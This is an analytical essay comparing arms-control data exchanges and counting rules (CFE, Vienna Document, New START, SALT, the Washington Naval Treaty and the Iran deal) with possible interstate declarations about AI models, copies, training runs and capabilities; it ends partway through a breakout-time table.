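# What states could declare about their AI: capability and countable inventories in interstate transparency

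## What do arms-control declarations contain, and why can a count reassure?

In arms control, rival states agree to restrain their armed forces or to inform one another about them. For about fifty years governments, first in Europe and North America and later in most of the world, have sent each other notices of their exercises and lists of their tanks, aircraft, missiles and bases, so that none has to guess at a rival's strength and prepare for the worst. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has military uses too, and two states that fear each other's AI could in principle do the same. The difficulty is choosing what to declare. The older exchanges are a sensible place to start because they have a long record, including some bad results.

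A confidence-building measure is a step states take to reduce the fear of attack or misjudgment, usually by sharing information, and it need not limit anything. A declaration is a formal statement by one state to others about what it holds, does or intends. A data exchange is a set of declarations that several states make on a fixed schedule and in a fixed format. Verification means checking whether a declaration is true and complete. Inspectors do some of this on the ground, and states do the rest with their own satellites and other sensors, called "national technical means", which work without the help of the state being watched.

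States can share military data without agreeing to limit their forces. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe. Under its *Global Exchange of Military Information* (1994), they report their forces to each other but accept neither ceilings nor verification. Russia now does nearly the opposite with its nuclear weapons. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament in February 2026 that Russia still keeps to the ceilings of its expired treaty with the United States, but the two sides no longer exchange the data that would show it. The data probably matter more for reassurance than the ceiling does. A general who knows that a neighbour has 500 tanks can plan around that number whether or not a treaty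 caps it, but has to guess at the number if there is only a ceiling that nobody can check.

### The exchanges on conventional forces

The Vienna Document is the OSCE's main set of confidence-building measures. States adopted it in 1990 and last revised it in 2011, and it binds them politically, without the legal force of a treaty. The OSCE, in *Key documents*, lists its parts: an annual exchange of military information, advance notice and observation of major military activities, inspections and evaluation visits, and contacts between armed forces. The exchange takes place in Vienna each December. It covers forces in Europe as far east as the Urals and in Central Asia, and it sets out how each army organises its units, where they sit, how many people serve in them and which major weapons they hold. (States also exchange statements of defence policy, which are declarations of a different kind.)

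Inspectors can then check the declarations on site, though a state need accept only three inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. Between 1992 and 2012, states carried out an average of about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year. Russia suspended implementation in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and ended it permanently that March, after invading Ukraine. The German Federal Foreign Office reports in *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) that Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the document only in part, but that the rest of the OSCE area still carries out many of its measures. So the exchange still works in 2026, but mostly among states that have little reason to fear each other.

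The Global Exchange covers more territory but includes no verification. By 30 April each year, each state reports the major weapons and personnel its conventional forces had worldwide on 1 January. A government that receives a report can do little more than compare it with the previous year's and with its own intelligence. The exchange is still an OSCE commitment. Russia continued to report after it annexed Crimea in 2014, but it is unclear whether it still does.

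The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly set up in 1991, is looser still. Governments report their yearly imports and exports in seven categories of major weapons, including battle tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. They can choose whether to report their holdings and their purchases from domestic factories, although a nervous neighbour would most like to see the holdings. In its *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, set a deadline of 31 May and counted 75 national reports in 2025, up from 71 the year before. UNODA counts 175 states that have reported at least once since the register began, so most governments have taken part at some time, but well under half do so in a given year. Unlike a plain list of holdings, the register lets readers compare two states' reports of the same shipment and spot a mismatch,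 because one state's export is another's import.

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990) went much further. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in November 1990. It covered battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and capped tanks at 40,000, half for each bloc. Its purpose was to impede "surprise attacks or large-scale offensives", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022).

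The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (1990) required each state to hand over detailed data every 15 December, valid for the coming 1 January. The data started with the chain of command down to brigade or regiment. For each unit that held treaty weapons, the state gave a name, a peacetime location with coordinates, and the number of weapons, broken down by type for divisions and smaller units. It also listed storage sites, repair units, military schools, tanks held by internal security troops, and tanks awaiting disposal. Between exchanges, a state had five days to report any change of 10 percent or more in a unit's holdings of a weapon category, and it had to announce permanent changes of structure 42 days ahead. According to an *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty's text, inspectors had a larger quota of visits in the first 120 days after the treaty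 took effect than in later years, so that they could check the opening figures.

Almost none of this survives between Russia and NATO. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended theirs. But four Balkan states still exchange weapons data and inspect each other under a smaller regional arrangement, according to the OSCE's *Counting weapons, building peace*. A wider revival looks distant. On 6 December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, the head of Russia's delegation to the arms-control talks in Vienna, questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in a future mechanism, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

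### New START and one real exchange

New START, which took effect in February 2011, was the last treaty that limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists ceilings of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The two governments exchanged data twice a year on the numbers, types and locations of everything under the treaty. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At those bases, inspectors picked one missile and counted the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect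 their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

The public saw little of this. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, complained that the first fact sheet held only six numbers, three for each side. Those six are still enough to show how an exchange works. The last full set gives the counts as of 1 September 2022. The Russian foreign ministry published it that October, according to TASS's *Russia, US exchanged weapons counts under New START Treaty in September* (2022). The table shows it beside the figures from six months earlier.

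| | Limit | Russia, March 2022 | Russia, September 2022 | US, March 2022 | US, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,474 | 1,549 | 1,515 | 1,420 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 526 | 540 | 686 | 659 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 761 | 759 | 800 | 800 |

Warhead numbers changed by 5 or 6 percent in half a year, while the total number of launchers hardly changed, because a state can add warheads to an existing missile far faster than it can build a silo or a submarine. The treaty therefore capped launchers, including empty ones, to keep either side from holding a large reserve for a sudden expansion. The warhead figure is also partly a convention. A heavy bomber can carry 16 to 20 weapons, but these are normally kept in storage, and inspectors would find none on the aircraft. So the two sides agreed to count every bomber as one warhead.

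Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and had stopped sending notifications by the next month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Washington never formally answered a Russian offer to observe its limits for another year. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the offer did not include verification. It also quotes the US government's compliance report for 2024, in which officials judged that Russia was probably near the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. So after more than a year without data or inspections, American officials could no longer tell whether Russia was complying, but they still thought any excess was small, which means the old counts were losing their value slowly.

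### Five conditions for a reassuring count

That slow decay gives a way to work out why counts reassure. Suppose a state declares N units of some weapon. Its rival does not really care about N. It cares about the worst it could face before the next declaration, which is roughly

worst case = v × (N + h + r × T)

where h is the number of units the state could be hiding, r is the fastest rate at which it could build more, T is the time until the next declaration, and v is the military worth of one unit. Take a state that declares 1,000 tanks, might hide 50 and could build 10 a month. A year later its rival faces at most 1,170, and can plan for that. If the same state could build 1,000 a month, the worst case would be 13,050 and the declaration, although perfectly honest, would be worthless.

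A count therefore reassures when the units are discrete, slow and costly to make, closely tied to military power, attributable to one state, and checkable. Tanks meet all five conditions unusually well.

States can declare a count only if the units are discrete. The European treaty defined a battle tank by measurable physical features, as an armoured vehicle weighing at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a gun of at least 75 millimetres that turns through a full circle. Two officers from hostile armies could therefore inspect the same tank park and reach the same count. Other vehicles included marginal cases, so negotiators required states to declare "look-alikes", such as vehicles built on the same body as an armoured personnel carrier, to keep inspectors from mistaking them for concealed weapons.

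For tanks, r is small because building them is slow and expensive. It takes factories, steel, engines and trained workers, and even a country that is reducing its tank force does so gradually. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Statistical Bulletin 4.02* (2014) shows British tank holdings under the treaty falling by 9 percent in a year, and the ministry's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017) shows a fall of 6 percent. In both cases the previous year's figure was still accurate to within a tenth, so an annual exchange is frequent enough for tanks.

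Knowing v is useful because v is tied to military power. To break through a defended front in Europe and hold the ground behind it, an army needed large numbers of tanks, along with artillery and aircraft. A state without them could not mount the attack its neighbours feared most. The link was never exact, since a forty-year-old tank and a new one both count as one, which is presumably part of why states had to report holdings by type. An accurate count can also become a worse measure of the threat over time, so negotiators have sometimes had to change what they counted.

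Attribution is easy to overlook with tanks, because each one belongs to a named brigade under one government's command and cannot serve two armies at once. Even so, the protocol needed rules for tanks that moved, because a state could otherwise lower its count by moving part of its army outside the treaty area. Equipment passing through the area did not count unless it stayed longer than seven days, and states reported each year what they had brought in and taken out.

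Declarations can also be checked, which keeps h small. Satellites find many tanks because tanks are large, sit in the open or in big sheds, and have to be driven about so that crews stay in practice. Inspectors with a list of coordinates can visit a site and compare what they see with what the state declared. If a state has falsified a fraction f of its sites and inspectors choose k sites to visit at random, the chance of finding at least one false site is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. If one site in ten is false and inspectors make ten visits, the chance is 65 percent, and the state runs the same risk again the next year. The covers on New START warheads let inspectors confirm a number without learning how the weapon works, and states would hardly agree to inspections otherwise.

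The conditions are matters of degree, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another. Warheads on a missile meet two conditions poorly, because a state can add them fairly quickly and a nose cone hides them from satellites. New START compensated with on-site inspections and the ceiling on launchers, which are slow to build and easy to see.

Even a count that meets all five conditions bounds only what a rival could do, and doesn't show what it will do. In early 2022, other states could see Russian forces massing near Ukraine. In January Russia turned away a planned Latvian inspection of its Bryansk and Smolensk regions. On 11 February Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of the build-up. Russia let the 48-hour deadline pass and stayed away from the emergency meeting that followed. The invasion began on 24 February. The refusals were informative, and Latvia's defence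 minister said at the time that they suggested Russia had something to hide, but no count of tanks would have settled whether Russia would invade. The OSCE maintains that states which share information and submit to verification are less likely to misread each other. That is plausible but hard to test, since the states that share most freely tend to be on tolerable terms already.

### How an AI model is built and run

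A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions or more. A fixed procedure combines the weights with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. The weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, and they are stored as a file that anyone with access can copy.

Developers produce the weights by training. In the first and usually longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments slightly more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better, and perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. Later stages train the model on worked examples, human judgments of its answers, and tasks whose results a computer can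 check. These stages turn a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself.

AI models require a vast amount of arithmetic, which developers run on AI accelerators, or AI chips, processors built to do this arithmetic quickly. Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips as a number of "H100-equivalents", after the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, but in practice developers get perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, 50,000 H100s would take about two months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The chips sit in data centers, large buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another.

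Running a trained model, called inference, uses the same sorts of chips as training, often in the same buildings. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but an organisation that runs thousands of agents around the clock can use a great deal in total. Extra computing during inference also improves results, because the model can reason for longer or make several attempts and keep the best.

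What a model can do depends on more than its weights. Scaffolding is the software, tools and instructions that let a model act as an agent, such as a web browser, a place to run code, a file for notes, or a program that splits a job among several copies of the model. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through better prompting, better tools, more computing or some further training. The same weights can fail a task under one setup and succeed under another, and users sometimes find abilities months after release that the developer had missed. Training methods also improve, which raises algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing. As it rises, developers can train stronger models on the same number of chips.

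Developers and governments run capability evaluations, which test a model's ability in a particular area, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. Some have also set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which stricter safeguards or duties begin.

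## Why does counting AI models or copies say so little?

The AI declaration most like a tank inventory would be a list of a state's models, or a count of the copies it holds. Copies are quick to make. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, so a new copy takes about 21 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If a data center duplicates all its copies at that rate, ten become ten thousand in about three and a half hours, and the main expense is the disks. The rate of building, r in the worst-case formula, is then so high that the declared number hardly matters. Pathogens cause a similar problem because they can be regrown from a single vial.

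It is also unclear what counts as a copy. It could be a file on a disk, a set of weights loaded into the memory of a group of chips, or a single agent at work, and one loaded set of weights can serve many agents at once. "Model" is not much better defined. Developers update their models, compress them to run on cheaper machines and tune them for particular customers, each time producing different weights. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts more than 200,000 that generate text, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Most are presumably adaptations of far fewer originals, but negotiators would need a rule for deciding which ones are, and models have no obvious equivalent of the weight and gun calibre that can be used to define a tank.

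Counting models also doesn't show who can use them. Anyone with enough chips can run Kimi K3, and ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) notes that it has been making inroads in the United States. Theft makes this worse because a copied model, unlike a stolen tank, isn't missing from its owner's inventory. The owner's declaration stays accurate while the thief gains the whole capability. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives the example of LLaMA, which leaked onto the message board 4chan although Meta, its developer, had tried to limit access.

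An inspector could confirm that a declared file exists, but could not show that no other disk in the country holds the same file, or a better one. Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could update its software after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a 2023 workshop, explains that efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that other experts can check against an objective standard, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI still lacks anything comparable.

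### What a rival learns from China's register

China already publishes a count of this general kind, though not to reassure rivals. Its rules require companies to file a generative AI service if it has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains. Roughly, that means chatbots and similar services open to the public. The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice issued on 20 November. By 31 October, companies had filed 1,245 services, and local offices had registered, on a separate list, another 955 apps and functions that only call a filed model. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations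 surge in 2025* (2026).

The number of services filed in China rose by 66 percent in ten months. A rival could not conclude from this that Chinese AI had become two-thirds more dangerous, as it might from a similar rise in tank numbers. The 133 services added in September and October include three that run on phones and one that simulates human companionship. Each adds one to the total, as would a service built on Kimi K3. A model that the army runs on its own network would have no reason to appear in the count, because it offers nothing to the public.

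The notice also lists only one service that changed its filing details in those two months. More than 1,100 services were already on the list, and companies very likely improved more than one of them, so the filings evidently do not track how good a service is.

A rival does learn something about the market from the filings, such as how quickly Chinese companies are bringing new services to the public. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's 200-odd filed models, about 30 percent of the national total, as an industrial success. That is a reasonable use of a register built to license public services, but it suggests another problem with using the count for security purposes, because officials who are proud of a rising count have little reason to keep trivial entries out of it.

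### What changes after the weights exist

Even a complete and honest list of a state's military models could go out of date without any new models, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure these improvements. It expresses each one as a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with C operations reaches some score after the improvement, and an unimproved model would need C′ training operations to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

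In one example from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a model with 6 billion weights proposed 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second version of it, tuned to recognise correct answers, picked the best. The pair beat a tuned model with 175 billion weights that had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the technique was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. The tuning used about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but answering a question then took about 200 times as much computing. Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and the extra training typically used less than 1 percent of the original compute. The researchers took their data from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also found that many gains were confined to one kind of task,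 so a 26-fold gain on school maths does not imply an equal gain in military usefulness.

The models in that survey are now very old, but newer evidence mostly points the same way, with some exceptions. One exception concerns the number of copies. Running more of them raises a count of copies, obviously, but it does not always raise capability. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave AI agents 24 hours to work on data-science contests that people had already entered. Three copies working side by side did no better, to any significant degree, than one. When the copies could also send each other messages, the share of attempts good enough for a medal fell from 56 to 33 percent. The three copies shared one machine, which may have slowed them down, and work that divides cleanly, such as probing thousands of networks for weaknesses,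 should gain much more from numbers. Speed matters as well. A hundred copies on chips that are twice as fast do about twice the work, and a declaration would still give their number as a hundred. (How many copies a stock of chips can run is a separate calculation.)

Changing a model's scaffolding would not change the number of models or copies. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the largest improvement by far came from letting a model work directly where its code ran, so that it could inspect the data and fix its own errors, instead of writing a whole program as text for someone else's software to run. More elaborate scaffolding added nothing significant for strong models. Four published systems, most of them built around several cooperating agents, did no better than one plain session. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), however, found that a small change to an agent's written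 instructions raised its average score in all four set-ups of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, and in seven of eight maze comparisons. The change made little difference to command-line tasks, and it raised running costs. A strong model may therefore need little more than good access to tools, but an operator can supply that access at any time, and a rival reading a list of weights would not know whether the operator had done so.

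Longer reasoning has probably been the biggest change since 2023. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's first reasoning models with GPT-4o, the ordinary model they were probably built from. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match them on maths and science tests, although the reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more compute to train. A similar comparison of two Claude models from the American developer Anthropic suggested that about half of the gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model think for longer. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, and about a tenth of the benchmarks it looked at showed no improvement. Still, the gain from longer thinking is very awkward for a declaration, because an operator gets it by changing a setting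 and paying for more computing. Test scores rise with the computing spent on them for the same reason. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the same point about monitoring, that reasoning can add capabilities without a new training run.

Further training changes a model's weights, so a list of models might record it. The effects can be large. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after pretraining are equivalent to tripling efficiency each year. AI agents can now do some of this work themselves. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), the best agent raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a school maths test, from 20 to nearly 56 percent, though across all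 the tests the models that agents trained scored far below the developers' own tuned versions. A register would need a rule for tuned versions. Counting each one as a new model would fill the list with thousands of trivial entries, as has happened on Hugging Face, but leaving them out would allow a model to become much more dangerous under an unchanged name.

Distillation is further training of a weaker model on answers collected from a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open model trained on the worked answers of commercial models went from under 1 percent on the maths test GSM8K to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on bare questions and answers got it only to 3 percent, so most of the gain came from the written reasoning. On a harder maths test, the small model reached just 12 to 16 percent,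 and bare questions and answers would have got it to 11. Davidson and colleagues point out that distillation also needs a better model to learn from, so it helps developers who are behind to catch up but does little for the leader.

Distillation has become a dispute between states. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies and concluded that the practice significantly shortened development times and cut costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, ABC News reported. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of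 US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that shares the agencies' concern, concedes that a narrowing gap in test scores does not alone show that distillation was the cause. Even if the American figures are exaggerated, the laboratory results show that ability can pass from one country's models to another's through what look like ordinary questions and answers. Such a transfer would give the teacher model's country nothing new to declare and add at most one model to the student's country's count.

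### A register of the leading models only

A register limited to frontier models would avoid many of these problems. Few organisations can train such a model, and each attempt takes months and a great many chips. Most of these organisations guard the weights closely, and a copy, stolen or not, is useless without chips to run it on. A leading state might have a dozen models to list, and adding another would be slow and expensive, like building a submarine.

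A list of declared models would show a rival which companies or ministries can build at that level, how often they do so, and whether a military model descends from a commercial one that the rival's own experts can test. States could back up the entries with records of each training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes records that include the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights, in enough detail for someone to repeat part of the run in a data center that both sides trust. It estimates that operators could start keeping such records within a year. But the check requires access to code, which a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. It would also confirm only that a declared model came from the declared run. A state would have to account for its chips to show that there was no other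 run.

An incomplete declaration matters more for models than for tanks. A few hidden tanks add little to an army, but a state that declares a dozen models and hides one may have hidden its best, which could be worth more than all the others together.

Some strong models, such as Kimi K3, have weights that anyone can download. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP puts Kimi K3 at 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163. That five-point gap is small compared with the gap of about 26 points between the best American and Chinese models in September 2023. A state with no entries on the register could download Kimi K3 and, if it had the chips, run a model close to the best.

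The remaining weakness of any register of finished models is timing. Daley observes that if monitors detect a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they have information but no warning. States could fix this by declaring large training runs before they begin, as in the agreement Daley uses as a test case, but they would need a threshold for what counts as large, and that agreement defines it by the amount of computing used.

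## What did negotiators do when the thing they counted stopped measuring the threat?

Nuclear negotiators faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s, when missiles changed but the treaties kept counting launchers. Neither they nor the negotiators of other arms agreements found a perfect unit to count. They revised the counting rule or accepted a number they knew was wrong, and sometimes that was good enough.

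### Launchers, warheads and throw-weight

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced their first agreement, SALT I, in May 1972. It froze land-based launchers at 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and capped submarine launch tubes at 710 and 950. Launchers were an obvious thing to count because satellites could see them. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) provided for no inspectors and relied on national technical means, which each side promised not to obstruct. But it let both sides put better missiles in the same silos, and it set no limit on warheads.

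By then the United States had finished testing MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets, and had begun to deploy them. The American *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) projected that MIRVs would take the Minuteman force, the main land-based missile, from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100 without new silos. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, quotes a White House letter from June 1972 that lists about 5,900 warheads on 1,710 American missiles, compared with 3,700 warheads for the Soviet Union. The United States therefore had over half again as many warheads as the Soviet Union, even though the Soviet Union had over a third more launchers.

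Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974, sooner than Washington had expected, and then added about 500 warheads a year. Accounts differ on whether anyone could have prevented this. A 1972 White House paper published by the State Department calls a MIRV ban unobtainable. Kieninger argues that Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, designed the American offer so that Moscow would refuse it. The offer required on-site inspections, although Kissinger's own science advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without them. That evidence suggests the negotiations never tested whether a ban was obtainable.

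Later treaties still counted launchers but gave them different weights. SALT II, the 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, treated every launcher of a type tested with MIRVs as a MIRV launcher, whatever it held. START, the 1991 treaty, assigned each missile type a number of warheads, usually the most it had carried in a test, and multiplied that by the number of launchers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains. This worked because a rival could watch test flights, even though it couldn't see inside a silo. START also tried to stop states from testing a big missile with one warhead and adding more later. In the text hosted by Equipo Nizkor, the warhead count for a new single-warhead type had to be at least 40 percent of its payload divided by the weight of the lightest warhead it had flown with, rounded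 down. A missile that could lift 1,000 kg and had flown with one 150 kg warhead would count as carrying two.

That payload is called throw-weight, and for several years American officials argued over whether it was the better unit. Soviet missiles were bigger, and during the SALT II talks, Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that the Soviet Union led by up to 120 percent in throw-weight while the United States had almost twice as many warheads. It quoted the Harvard professor Paul Doty as saying that American hawks based their arguments on throw-weight and doves on warheads.

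The Defense Department's official history, *SALT II*, describes the same split inside the government. Defence secretary James Schlesinger feared that large Soviet missiles with accurate MIRVs could destroy American silos in a surprise attack, and wanted rough equality in throw-weight. Kissinger preferred units that Moscow might accept, such as launchers or MIRVed missiles. In August 1974 Kissinger suggested letting the Soviet Union have more launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVed ones. Schlesinger answered that MIRVs were "a lot of crap", because the warheads on America's newest submarine missile were too weak and inaccurate to destroy a silo.

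Pentagon officials recognised that throw-weight would matter less each year, because as guidance improved, a smaller warhead could destroy the same silo. START limited launchers and warheads as well as throw-weight, which it capped at 3,600 tonnes. New START dropped the throw-weight limit in 2010. By then the heaviest Russian missiles were ageing and the factory that had built them was in Ukraine (Pifer, *New START*, 2010), so American negotiators saw no reason to bargain over those missiles.

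### Why a bomber counted as one warhead

START's attribution rule heavily overcounted warheads. The United States had removed many warheads from its missiles, and 100 silos that had stood empty for years still counted as full. New START therefore counted the warheads actually on each missile.

The same method would have given zero for bombers, whose weapons are normally in storage. The United States wanted to count the stored weapons at bomber bases, but Russia refused to open the bunkers, according to Kristensen (2010), so the two sides agreed to count one warhead per bomber. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes a "warhead" in the treaty as a unit of account. The table applies both treaties' rules to the forces of 2009 and early 2010, using figures from Pifer and Kristensen.

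| | START rule | New START rule | Estimated real number |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | over 5,900 | about 1,650 | 2,100–2,200 |
| Russia | almost 3,900 | about 1,740 | 2,600–2,700 |

Both governments accepted the false number partly because they feared bombers less than missiles. Bombers take hours to arrive, can turn back and have to get past air defences, so they are poor weapons for a surprise attack. The governments could also easily work out the largest possible error. Satellites could still count the aircraft, and each side knew from 15 years of START what the other's bombers could carry, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) notes. The 36 Russian bombers at Engels air base, for example, counted as 36 warheads, but each could carry up to 16, so an American planner could assume at most 576 on a single mission.

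Kristensen objected that the rule left room under the ceiling for more warheads on missiles, which are faster than bombers, and asked why negotiators had not counted ten or twelve warheads per bomber. The objection is strong against New START as a limit on weapons but weaker against it as a source of information, because inspectors could check the missile warheads directly.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no shared counting rule, so each government used its own definition of a deployed warhead. The United States included bombs stored at bomber bases, and over the following years moved many of them to central storage, which lowered its total. Russia counted no bomber weapons at all. A shared rule was easier to work with than two national definitions, even when the number it produced was wrong. The shared rule has now lapsed with New START, and half a year after that treaty expired, Washington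 and Moscow were not discussing a successor, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

### Warships built to the limit

Counting rules can also change what states count. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their largest warships by displacement, in tons, and by gun calibre. They could not agree on a total for cruisers, because Britain believed it needed 70 to police its empire. The treaty therefore did not limit the number of ships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, according to the history site Naval Gazing (2018).

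The 10,000-ton limit came from an existing British class, and navies soon treated it as the standard design. The first American cruisers built under the treaty were just below 10,000 tons, and in the words of a history by StMU Research Scholars, "the ceiling had become the floor". By 1930 the United States planned 23 such ships, according to *Treaty Results*, a newspaper report of the time. In another report, *Smaller Cruisers*, the British Admiralty maintained that 10,000 tons had always been too much. So the limit probably made cruisers larger than at least one signatory wanted.

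Ships of the same tonnage could also differ in strength. Designers learned to save weight elsewhere and use it for armour, so the last American cruisers of the series had much heavier deck protection within the same limit, as *Show New Cruisers Well Protected* reported. The treaty let each navy convert two existing large hulls into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. A U.S. Navy history suggests that this encouraged conversions the negotiators may not have intended. Carriers then became more important than battleships, which the treaty was mainly meant to restrain.

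Negotiators kept changing the rules. In 1930 they capped the number of large cruisers, and the United States agreed to complete no more than fifteen before 1936. In 1936 they failed to agree on how much each navy could have, so they gave up limits on total tonnage. They kept limits on the size and guns of individual ships, lowered the limit for new cruisers to 8,000 tons, and promised to tell one another about their building programmes in advance (Naval Gazing, 2019). A declaration without a limit gives designers less reason to build up to a particular number, though governments may still want to declare one that makes them look good.

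### Enrichment capacity and breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers is the closest precedent for declaring capacity instead of weapons. Iran had no bombs to count, so the negotiators limited its means of making bomb material. They wanted to raise breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb, to about a year.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 27 kg of uranium enriched to over 90 percent. Centrifuges do the enriching, and engineers measure their output in separative work units (SWU). One bomb takes about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. The time is then simply

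breakout time = W / (n × e)

where W is the work still to do, n is the number of centrifuges and e is the SWU each performs in a year. Iran's first model, the IR-1, managed 0.75 to 1.

W, the enrichment work left to make a bomb, depends on the stock of partly enriched uranium, because the early stages take most of the work. The blogger strategicsimplicity estimates in *Coming Up Short* that the last step, from 3.67 percent to 90 percent, takes only about 1,000 SWU. Before the deal, Iran had roughly seven tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for about seven warheads after further enrichment, or about a tonne per warhead, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran’s Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. The deal cut the stock to 300 kg, about 30 percent of the amount needed for one bomb, which would save roughly 1,200 of the 5,000 SWU and leave 3,800. It also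 cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060.

| | Centrifuges (n) | SWU a year each (e) | Work left (W) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
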